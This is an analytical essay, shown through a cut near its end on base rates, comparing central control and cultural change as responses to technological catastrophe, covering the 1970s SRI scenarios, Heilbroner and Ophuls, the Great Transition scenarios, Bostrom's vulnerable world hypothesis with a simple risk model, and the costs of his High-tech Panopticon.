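# Central Control and Cultural Change as Ways to Avoid Technological Catastrophe

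## Two answers to the danger of powerful technology

Technological catastrophe is the devastation of civilisation through the use, misuse or side effects of technology. It could take the form of a nuclear war, the release of an engineered pathogen, or the gradual ruin of the soil, water and climate on which industrial societies depend. As technology advances, more people and governments become able to cause harm on that scale, some of them unintentionally.

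Writers on the subject have proposed two main remedies, central control and cultural change. Under central control, a state or a world body monitors what people do, prohibits dangerous activities and enforces the prohibition. Cultural change shifts widely held values and norms so that fewer people or states want to do the dangerous thing. For example, under central control, a laboratory that could make a lethal virus would need a licence and undergo inspections, and a biologist who made the virus without permission would go to prison. If cultural change succeeded, the biologist would consider it disgraceful to make the virus and would refuse even if no inspector ever came.

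Central control and cultural change can interfere with each other. Emerging values are those gaining ground in a society but not yet reflected in its institutions, such as personal autonomy and participation in decisions. A government that watches its citizens closely to prevent a catastrophe may be doing so just as they come to expect more privacy and more say. The best-known recent statement of the underlying problem is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing, governance or motives change greatly. A group of American futures researchers had already encountered the choice between control and cultural change around 1970, while working on education policy.

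### The Stanford scenarios

In 1968 the US Office of Education launched two research centres to study possible futures for American society and what they implied for schools. One was at Syracuse University and the other at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a California think tank that did contract research for business, government and the military. Willis Harman, a former engineering professor at Stanford University, directed the SRI centre. Oliver Markley, who worked on the project and later taught social psychology, recalled in 2024 that the team included two engineers, a political scientist, a social psychologist, a historian and an economist. He also recalled that two members were liberals, one was a militarily minded conservative, one was an atheist and one was a mystic, and that the team had arguments.

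The team wanted to map the plausible histories of the United States from 1970 to 2000. Russell Rhyne, an operations analyst who had earlier worked on counterinsurgency, supplied the method. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017) reconstructs it from the project's reports. Rhyne divided society into six sectors: economics, internal politics, science and technology, foreign relations, US demographic patterns and world population. For each sector he listed about five or six possible conditions, which he called factors. The economic factors included prosperous free enterprise, depression, successful or unsuccessful government control, and communalism. The analysts combined one factor from each sector to describe a complete state of society, and gave each state a code such as E3I3S1D1H1F1.

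Most of these combinations make no sense, so the next step was to remove them. Rhyne compared factors two at a time in a matrix and asked whether they could exist together. He worked with pairs because six sectors with five factors each give 15,625 (5⁶) conceivable states, far too many to consider one by one. Six sectors form only 15 pairs, each with 25 combinations of factors, so 375 judgements cover the whole matrix. A single incompatible pair of factors eliminates all 625 states that contain it. But three factors may be compatible in pairs and still be impossible together, so the analysts also had to examine each remaining state as a whole.

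Finally the team asked which surviving state could plausibly follow which. Linking the states in time produced a tree, with the present as its trunk and the possible conditions of the year 2000 at the tips of its branches. The researchers drew the tree along two dimensions. One ran from an open, flexible, decentralised society that tolerated diversity to an authoritarian, violent and bureaucratic one. The other measured how "adept" a society was, meaning both able and motivated to control its own course. Separating the two dimensions was sensible because it allows for a society that steers its technology well without being authoritarian, and for an authoritarian society that steers badly.

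In their introduction to the 1982 edition of *Changing Images of Man*, a later SRI study by Campbell, Elgin and colleagues, Markley and Harman write that only a handful of "some fifty" highly plausible future histories were desirable by usual standards. (Fosbrook, citing a 1971 report, puts the number of plausible futures at over forty.) The cause was what the group called the world macro-problem, in which population growth, resource depletion and pollution are so connected that a remedy for one tends to aggravate another.

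That finding is weaker than the elaborate method behind it suggests. Rhyne himself admitted that some of his steps were hard to keep clearly in mind and to explain to others, and Fosbrook finds the attempt to combine intuition with mathematical procedure unconvincing. A more serious difficulty is that Harman held the conclusion before he had the method, since he already believed that the basic premises of industrial society caused its problems. Before using Rhyne's trees, his group tried the scenarios of the Hudson Institute, a rival think tank under the strategist Herman Kahn, and then mathematical methods and technological forecasting. According to Fosbrook, these did little to confirm the group's hypothesis.

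If forty-five histories out of fifty are bad, it also does not follow that the chance of a bad outcome is 90 per cent, because the number of branches depends on how finely the analysts chose to divide them. Scenarios show what the analysts found plausible, but they are not evidence of what works. Markley and Harman pointed out in their defence that other investigators had reached similar conclusions by other means, and cited *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, resources and pollution. This agreement is some support for taking the macro-problem seriously, but it does not show which remedy would succeed.

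### What the better futures seemed to need

The SRI group wrote five prose scenarios based on the trees. In "Violence Escalated", trust breaks down throughout society, and the authorities rely more and more on force while their bureaucracies stay rigid. In another, high economic growth continues and pollution comes under control, but inequality remains. In a third, "'War' on Ecosystem Imbalance", the country fights pollution on a large scale and redistributes enough wealth to end domestic poverty. This third scenario held the group's attention, and its members began to ask how such large changes could happen.

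Markley and Harman's answer was mostly cultural. They wrote in the introduction to *Changing Images of Man* that any of the more desirable paths would likely require fundamental changes in how industrial culture is organised, including its laws, attitudes, ethics and even the way people conceive of human nature. They listed laws first, so even the researchers most committed to cultural change did not expect new attitudes alone to be enough.

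Markley reports that by 1971 the group was putting three policy questions to its clients. Should government limit the long-term exponential growth of population and economic production to avoid ecological disruption? Should it analyse the impact of new and rapidly growing technologies and regulate them to avoid major harm? Should it reduce economic inequality at home and abroad? The first two are proposals for central control in the sense used here, and the third is about fairness. None of them concerns policing. Markley presents them as questions for debate and does not tie the handful of good futures to any particular level of strictness in population policy or technology regulation, so his account does not support the claim that the Stanford trees proved the need for strong control.

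Harman said more about the role of authority in his later work. The National Research Council's *Energy Choices in a Democratic Society* (1980), a report to inform American energy policy, presented his vision, labelled "Plenitude", alongside three others: Kahn's "Superindustrial"; "Small Is Beautiful", named after the economist E. F. Schumacher's book; and "Minimum Feasible", which drew on the social critic Ivan Illich. The four visions differ sharply on who should hold power and what people would come to want.

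| Future | Where power goes | What people value |
|---|---|---|
| Superindustrial | Further into federal government and multinational corporations | Wealth, luxury, leisure |
| Plenitude | Up to world agreements and down to localities, with federal guidance | Frugality, self-development, participation |
| Small Is Beautiful | To the lowest level that can do the job | Modest comfort, satisfying work |
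| Minimum Feasible | To small communities that cooperate voluntarily | Close relationships, self-sufficiency |

Plenitude relies on a good deal of central control, including a world population covenant, a nuclear peacekeeping covenant, an ocean management authority and a world food stockpile, and it treats guidance by the federal government as crucial. It also gives emerging values an unusually prominent place. Full and valued participation becomes a new political right, and many people choose a simple life because they prefer it. Harman saw a danger in combining central control with new values. According to the National Research Council's summary of his view, the move to a more frugal society would be difficult and would carry a great risk of an authoritarian government taking over to maintain stability.

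Harman's safeguard was the change in values itself. If most people understand why the society needs new goals, and make their own decisions accordingly, the government has fewer unwilling people to coerce and less of an excuse to concentrate power. This is plausible, but the pressure for control would be greatest early in the transition, when the fewest people had changed their minds. Harman proposed new structures for citizen participation to cover that period, at every level from local to global, but a sceptic would doubt that they could be built under stress.

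Advocates of the other futures in the table disputed his framing of the problem. Kahn's school held that normal market mechanisms could handle most of the damage once prices included the costs of pollution, and that the level of management required was "not remarkably high". Illich's side saw heavy control as a consequence of heavy energy use. In their view, a society that consumes too much has to protect its environment from itself, which requires more social control, larger central government and rule by technicians. It could avoid an overbearing state by consuming less, so that its environment needed less protection. Schumacher's principle put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to take a function away from a lower level of organisation.

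The cultural route also had a difficulty that Harman never quite settled. His team held that the industrial outlook, with its faith in command and control over technology, was bound to fail. Yet in February 1972 he told a White House conference on the future of industry that deliberate action could shape the future only to a limited extent. The transformation was either under way or it was not, he said, and people could choose to move with it or resist it. If that is right, cultural change is closer to a forecast than to a remedy, because nobody can decide to apply it. The Office of Education also doubted how useful such work was. By Fosbrook's account, the government cut the centre's funding in 1972 to seek answers to more immediate problems, and Harman continued at SRI with money from a private foundation.

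A remedy that works through shared values also needs some agreement about which values to share. Markley saw how hard such agreement can be to reach in 1971, when he put the three policy questions to about 150 people at the San Francisco chapter of the World Future Society. The society was founded on the premise that a better future will emerge if many people explore their hopes for it together. He asked the audience to confer in small groups and report back. Instead, one speaker after another argued for a favourite future and ignored what the last speaker had said. He appealed to them to connect their remarks, but they did the same thing again.

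In a show of hands, 63 per cent of the audience then identified as technological optimists and 25 per cent as pessimists, while 10 per cent looked to a transformation of society, as Harman did, and 2 per cent expected physical immortality. When Markley repeated the poll in Austin in 2008, he got roughly 25, 40, 30 and 5 per cent. He thinks this shows a major shift in perception. It may, but he gives both sets of figures from memory, and they come from two self-selected audiences in different cities.

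Markley believes that he disproved the society's founding premise, but one evening is too little evidence for that. His positive suggestion is more useful. He argues that people with opposed visions can produce something together if they agree on the purpose of the meeting, know what would count as success, have limited time and commit to keeping personal ideology out of the way. The SRI team met those conditions, but a whole society has no agreed purpose or deadline, and nobody can require its members to set their convictions aside.

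### Heilbroner, Ophuls and the case for authority

Other writers of the 1970s concluded that democracy would not survive the same pressures. Robert Heilbroner, an American economist, argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974) that population growth, nuclear weapons and the environmental limits to industrial growth would demand sacrifices that voters were unlikely to accept. He thought societies might get through only under governments that could command far more obedience than a democracy can. He based this view on how he thought people behave when they are frightened and short of time, and he did not welcome it.

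William Ophuls, a political scientist, came to a similar view in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He argued that individual liberty as Americans know it grew up when there was enough land and wealth for people to pursue their own interests without ruining one another. Once scarcity returns, people exercising the same liberty destroy the resources they share, much as Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 about herders on a common pasture. Somebody then has to impose limits, and because the limits are technically complicated, power tends to pass from voters to experts.

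Ophuls's argument leaves more room for cultural change than its reputation suggests. On his premises, a crowded society needs restraint, which can come from the citizens themselves. The state has to impose more of it when citizens restrain themselves less. Harman could have accepted all of this. He differed from Heilbroner and Ophuls mainly over how quickly people can learn to want less, and none of the three had measurements that could settle the matter.

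Critics disputed a different premise, that an authoritarian government would protect the environment. Rulers who silence complaints also silence the people who would have told them about problems such as a poisoned river. The Soviet Union had all the authority that Heilbroner thought might be necessary, and its planners used it to divert the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, most of which has since dried up. Robert Paehlke, a Canadian political scientist, added in 1988 that environmental protection in North America had tended to make government more open, through public hearings, impact assessments and access to official information. These replies seriously weaken the claim that authority is enough, but they do less to weaken the claim that some authority is necessary, since the protections Paehlke had in mind still relied on laws that governments enforced.

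### The Great Transition scenarios

The fullest later version of the contrast came from the Global Scenario Group. The Stockholm Environment Institute and the Tellus Institute, a research organisation in Boston, convened this international team in 1995, and Paul Raskin of Tellus was its leading figure. The group's essay *Great Transition* (2002) describes six possible paths for the world, three of which directly concern control and culture.

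In Policy Reform, governments take strong, coordinated action to reduce poverty and environmental damage, while what people want stays much the same. In Fortress World, reform fails and crises multiply. Elites retreat into protected enclaves and use force to keep order and secure resources, while the poor majority live outside with few rights. A Great Transition depends on a change in values. People come to care more about quality of life, solidarity with others and nature than about consumption, and they build new institutions to match.

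Two of the three paths therefore involve strong central authority, but they differ in whom the authority serves and whether most people consent to it. The group considered Policy Reform technically feasible but doubted that it was politically feasible. Governments would have to push against their own voters' consumer habits for decades, and the group could not see where the will for that would come from unless values changed as well. The argument is reasonable, and it implies that cultural change is a condition of effective control as well as an alternative to it.

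The same question applies to the group's preferred path, because describing a future in which values change does not explain what would change them. Raskin's answer was a worldwide citizens' movement to press for the transition. In *Journey to Earthland* (2016), more than a decade after the first essay, he still described that movement as the missing actor.

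## How motives and access combine into risk

Harman, Heilbroner and Raskin leave open how much danger control or cultural change would remove. Estimating that requires an account of how a new technology leads to catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixture of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and nobody who draws one can put it back. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

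Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

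The danger also depends on what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, a world order with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
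- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Because this condition could change, the hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

### Four vulnerabilities and four responses

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, each with an imagined case. In "easy nukes" (Type-1), anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If bombs were as easy to make as Bostrom imagines, some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen. The less destructive a weapon is, the easier it has to be to make before it threatens civilisation. A bomb of a few kilotons that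 takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might not threaten civilisation, but a pathogen that takes the same effort and kills billions would.

In a "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), powerful states have a strong reason to cause destruction, even though doing so is no easier than before. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither superpower could be sure it could retaliate, so whichever struck first would survive fairly well, and mutual fear could start a war.

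In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up without any actor having that much power. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, everyday activities such as driving and farming might have led to 15 or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C.

In the "surprising strangelets" scenario (Type-0), nobody has a bad motive. A physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. The chance of this is practically zero according to published analyses, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists expected their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

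Bostrom then considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives (which he calls preference modification), extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Cultural change is a form of preference modification, while the other three mostly rely on central control. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require stopping nearly all inventive activity, which he would count as a catastrophe in itself, but he supports slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He expects preference modification to give only very partial protection, and concludes that a general ability to stabilise the world requires both policing and global governance.

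### A simple model

Bostrom's preference for policing over changed motives is easier to assess with a formula. Suppose that N people are able to cause a catastrophe, that each has a chance p of trying in a given year, and that the authorities intercept a share q of the attempts. A given person then succeeds with probability p(1 − q). If people act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − p(1 − q)) multiplied by itself N times, which for small p is very close to exp(−pN(1 − q)). The yearly risk is therefore about

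1 − exp(−pN(1 − q)).

The table gives the result when p is one in a million. That value is an illustration, since nobody has measured p.

| People able to act (N) | No interception | No interception, p halved | 90% intercepted | 99.9% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 63% | 1.0% |

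With 10,000 people able to act, the risk of catastrophe is about 1 per cent a year. With 10 million, catastrophe is nearly certain within the year. Getting back to 1 per cent would require intercepting 99.9 per cent of attempts or reducing p a thousandfold. Even 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

In the formula, a tenfold fall in p has the same effect as intercepting 90 per cent of attempts, so the formula gives no reason to favour control over values. The effects also multiply. With 10 million people able to act, a tenfold fall in p and 99 per cent interception would together bring the risk down to 1 per cent. Licences and other restrictions on access reduce N, and a tenfold fall in N would have the same effect as one in p. The case for relying on policing therefore depends on the further claim that interception can come close to perfect while motives cannot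 change nearly as much.

People in the model can also differ in how dangerous they are. When the individual risks are small, only their total matters. Ten thousand people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying are as dangerous as a group of 9,999 harmless people and one person with a 1 per cent chance. Real populations are probably closer to the second case, and it could take fewer resources to find the few dangerous people than to improve everyone.

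### Why halving the residual may achieve little

In the top row of the table, halving p halves the risk. Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the expected risk from vulnerabilities like easy nukes by much less, perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If a new technology made it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure would be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is just as uncertain, so he spreads his belief about that number evenly on a logarithmic scale, giving the range from 1 to 10 as much weight as the range from 1,000 to 10,000.

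He does not show how he gets from there to 5 or 10 per cent, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which is at least 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose the number of attackers needed lies between 1 and 8,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a range of about 3.9 powers of ten. If the residual shrinks to 4,000, catastrophe is avoided only in the cases that need between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, which cover 0.30 of a power of ten. The risk therefore falls by 0.30/3.9, or about 8 per cent.

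The same method gives 10 per cent for a residual of a thousand people and 5 per cent for a residual of a million, so Bostrom's estimate depends little on the exact size of the group. By the same method, halving the risk would require the residual to shrink from 8,000 people to about 90.

The yearly model gives a different answer because it rests on more assumptions. In that model, one attacker is enough, p and N are known, and whether anyone succeeds in a given year depends on chance. In Bostrom's argument, every member of the residual acts once the technology is available, but the number of attackers needed is unknown. If estimates of that number could be off by a factor of a thousand, doubling or halving the residual would rarely change whether there are enough attackers.

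Adding similar uncertainty to the yearly model removes most of the disagreement. If the expected number of successful attempts a year could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average yearly risk is about 54 per cent. Halving p reduces it to about 49 per cent, a relative fall of 9 per cent.

Bostrom's argument is sound, but it applies equally to policing. If the police stopped 4,000 out of 8,000 attackers, the risk would fall by the same 8 per cent. He favours policing because he thinks surveillance could become almost perfectly reliable, whereas he can hardly imagine anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide that would remove nearly everyone from the residual. His claim about surveillance is harder to accept than his claim about the residual, because the High-tech Panopticon, the system he sketches for continuous monitoring, is hypothetical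 and its reliability is untested.

Small reductions can still be worthwhile. When the yearly risk is low, halving p roughly doubles the expected time until a catastrophe, which gives people longer to develop defences. Bostrom accepts that gaining a little time can help, especially just after a discovery, when only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use the new technology. At that stage, closer screening of job applicants could keep a destructive person away from it for the first few years.

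### Where Bostrom gives values more weight

Motives matter more when only a few actors have the power to cause devastation. In the safe first strike scenario, perhaps two superpowers or a handful of states have that power, so a change of attitude in even a few of them could greatly change the danger. Bostrom writes that the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks such a change would be hard to achieve, but easier than reforming almost every member of the apocalyptic residual. Domestic surveillance would help much less here, because the government running it may be the one planning to attack.

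Bostrom is more pessimistic about harms that build up from ordinary behaviour. Suppose almost anyone can take an action that saves them a certain fraction of their annual income, and civilisation collapses if half of the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, this would prevent the catastrophe only if the saving were between 1 and 2 per cent of income. If it were larger, too many people would still take the action.

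His evidence for the low figure is that most people give little to global charity. This evidence is weak, as he partly admits in a note, because people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good. The range from 1 to 2 per cent also covers more cases than it seems to. If the saving could be anything from 1 to 100 per cent of income, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale as in his other argument, about 15 per cent of cases would fall within that range.

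A government could also use a mild form of central control and tax the harmful action until it was no longer profitable. Bostrom agrees that a problem like worse global warming does not need intensive surveillance, because emissions take time to accumulate, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and a few can escape without disaster. He still thinks the problem needs global governance, because some states would leave the costly cuts to others.

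In another note, Bostrom mentions an indirect benefit of better values. If many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and lend more support to the strong governance he thinks necessary. He refers to work on moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of moral motives. The Global Scenario Group had made a similar point about its Policy Reform path. Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent doesn't include this benefit, because it covers only the direct effect of having fewer attackers.

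### How many people could do it

These calculations are more worrying if N is going to grow. Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, questions whether it is growing. Hanson, an economist, observes that many people in the technology industry believe guns, germs, hacking and other means let ever smaller groups do more damage, but he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them.

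He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, whose index of the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

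One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed that masses of nuclear weapons stood unguarded in eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed. The reader probably exaggerates how lax security was, but is right that a weapon can be much cheaper to steal than to make. A contagious pathogen is a bigger problem for Sandberg's comparison, because it multiplies without further spending by the attacker. Hanson's evidence also concerns the past, while the hypothesis is about technologies that do not exist yet. The lack of a trend is a reason to doubt that mass destruction will become easy soon, but a single discovery could make it easy.

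In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos tried to estimate how many people might gain that power through biology. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, and suspected that such civilisations do not last long. His formula is the yearly model without a separate term for interception. If E people or groups can end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so, civilisation survives for y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey). The median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years.

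To estimate E, he searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, about 180,000 of them on at least five papers. He argues that a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the ability to end civilisation. If P were one in ten million, the accumulated risk would then reach 1 per cent in about ten years. If all 180,000 had the ability, his formula would give a median survival time of about 39 years with the same P.

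Sotos also describes how medicine could spread the ability further. If hospitals one day treat cancer with viruses tailored to each patient, he estimates that perhaps a million people could be engineering viruses every working day. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would then require P to be below one in a billion, which he thinks human nature may not allow. The scenario is speculative, but in it any policy of restricting access would face a real difficulty, because patients would want these skills to spread.

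Sotos's survival times are much less reliable than his count of authors. Someone who has written five papers on genetics may not be able to design, produce and release a pathogen that ends civilisation, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people are engineering artificial organisms today. He has no data on P, and if his guess is a hundred times too high, his survival times are a hundred times too short. He also assumes that people act independently and that E and P stay constant, although one attack could inspire others or frighten governments into action.

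Better defences could make the model's results too gloomy. Sotos treats a working defence as a reduction in E, but he doubts that defences would keep up. Unless people already had a vaccine, somebody would have to detect the attack, identify the pathogen, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease took hold. The next attack might need a different remedy. He still recommends investing heavily in defence, which is sensible even to someone who doubts his numbers, because a vaccine protects people without anyone having to monitor attackers or change their minds.

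In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, would act earlier, before a dangerous technology exists. He objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, when new technologies grow out of existing ones by steps that experts can trace. He proposes a map of possible technologies that would show which ones are black balls, so that people could avoid developing them. Bostrom supports slowing dangerous technologies, which already requires some knowledge of this kind. But he also warns that risk assessment can itself produce dangerous information, and a good map of black balls would be very useful to anyone who wanted to develop one.

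### Who would want a catastrophe

Research on technological risk has paid more attention to weapons than to the people who might use them, as *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article compares two worlds. One has many weapons that could destroy it, and virtually every citizen can get them. The other has a single such weapon, which only a quarter of the population can get. Judged by technology alone, the second world is safer. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, makes a similar comparison but gives the many weapons to a peaceable species and the single weapon to a warlike one, which makes the world with many weapons safer. In the model, a large N can be harmless if p is small enough.

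Torres then asks who would press a button that ended the human species. Such a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most states and political terrorists don't meet these conditions, because they want to change the world and expect their side to live on in it. Even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

Torres thinks that people with private grievances are the largest category of those who might pass the test. The main example is the pair of teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They had also planted propane bombs, which failed to explode but could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres believes they would have pressed the button. That is a guess, since hating one's school is very different from hating humanity, but they did want to kill indiscriminately and were ready to die.

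The button test is too strict for Bostrom's hypothesis, because someone can kill 15 per cent of humanity without wanting to kill everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) later distinguished four aims dangerous people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Only someone who wants extinction has to accept that nobody will survive. Bostrom mentions al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both groups tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Al-Qaeda fails the button test but could still be among the actors who matter for the hypothesis.

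More people would therefore cause a catastrophe than would press the button, but nobody has established how many more. Bostrom's figure of more than one in a million is a judgement about how varied human character is, and he cites no survey or crime statistics for it. Deliberate attackers also account for only part of p because, as Torres points out, far more people could cause a disaster by mistake than on purpose. Preventing laboratory accidents takes careful working habits rather than general benevolence, and both a professional culture and an inspector can encourage those habits.

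Ćirković raises a different problem, which is that membership of the residual changes over time, like membership of the richest 1 per cent. If some people are permanently dangerous, a group of 10,000 licensed biologists either includes one of them or does not, and good screening at the start could remove most of the risk. But if people become dangerous later in life, the risk returns every year and employers have to keep screening.

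Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism is one of the things that make people dangerous. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so makes the world more vulnerable. He would rather limit the influence of totalitarian movements and deradicalise the people they have damaged. He thinks this could gain time even if some dangerous people always remained.

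A character in a novel is weak evidence for an effect on real populations. Ćirković also cites scholarship on the ideological fervour of totalitarian regimes, but he does not compare how many people turn to mass violence under more and less repressive governments.

The model does show how much surveillance would have to increase attempts to cancel out its own benefit. Surveillance that intercepts 90 per cent of attempts achieves nothing if it also makes people ten times as likely to try. If it intercepts 99.9 per cent, it would have to make them a thousand times as likely to try before the benefit disappeared. Ćirković's vicious circle is therefore a much more serious objection to a leaky system than to a nearly perfect one.

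## Surveillance and preventive policing

Bostrom's case for policing depends on surveillance that misses almost nobody. Harsh punishment is no substitute, because some members of the apocalyptic residual would attack even if they knew the police would catch them afterwards. The state therefore has to detect their preparations and stop them before they attack.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates how closely a state might have to watch people by describing how his High-tech Panopticon would work. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

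Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest the few people who ignore repeated warnings. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

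The system's software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other programs and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send anonymized footage to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would receive it, with the identity restored, only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation.

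How well preventive policing would work depends on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from activities that nobody wants to ban. Surveillance might easily detect someone assembling the glass, metal and battery of an "easy nuke", but officers would have very little time to respond. They would have more time to stop a biologist growing a pathogen, but the biologist's movements might be the same as those of a colleague working on a vaccine.

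Futurism's *Big Brother* wrongly reported that Bostrom suggests people adopt the tags. He chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could be misused, for instance by a despotic government protecting itself from rebellion. He argues that some vulnerabilities would require surveillance of this kind, which is a reason in its favour, but he says he offers no judgement on whether that reason outweighs the objections. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom, but its author conceded this point in the discussion of the essay.

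The first steps that Bostrom considers prudent are much narrower, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories and making biotechnology suppliers check their customers. But he warns that a full system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so he considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

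### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around 140 dollars, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At that price, monitoring 8.2 billion people would cost 1.15 trillion dollars. This is almost exactly 1 per cent of world GDP in 2025, which the International Monetary Fund puts at about 117 trillion dollars at market exchange rates. In 2019, when the paper came out, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP is a little over 200 trillion dollars and the share is below 0.6 per cent. Market rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras and data centres, and purchasing power parity is better for estimating the cost of local staff.

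The system would cost poor countries a larger share of their output than the world average. Where annual output per person is 1,000 dollars, it would cost 14 per cent of output. Richer countries would probably have to pay, because Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without safeguards if a single attack could kill billions.

The 140 dollars is a condition in his argument, and he does not estimate what the system would cost. Spread over 16 waking hours a day for a year, it comes to 2.4 cents an hour for the tag, data connection, storage, analysis and staff. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the cheaper commercial AI models that could interpret video, cost very roughly 6 to 13 cents per hour of footage at list prices, depending on the resolution. With one camera and one frame a second, a year of waking hours would cost about 350 to 750 dollars, so the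 analysis alone would have exceeded the whole budget. A simple program on the tag could reduce this cost by discarding uneventful footage. Paying a person two dollars an hour to watch the same footage would cost nearly 12,000 dollars, so AI has already removed most of the expense of watching it.

The budget also limits human review. Suppose an officer costs 14,000 dollars a year and there is one officer for every 1,000 wearers. The world would need 8.2 million officers, costing a tenth of the budget. An officer working 1,900 hours a year could spend less than two hours on each wearer. The software would have to dismiss all but about one hour in 3,000 of waking footage without missing a real attack.

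### Finding one person in a million

Even an accurate test will mostly flag the wrong people when the people it is meant to identify are very rare. This is the base-rate problem. If one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people is plotting mass destruction, there are 8,200 plotters. A test that detects all of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else also flags 8.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter.

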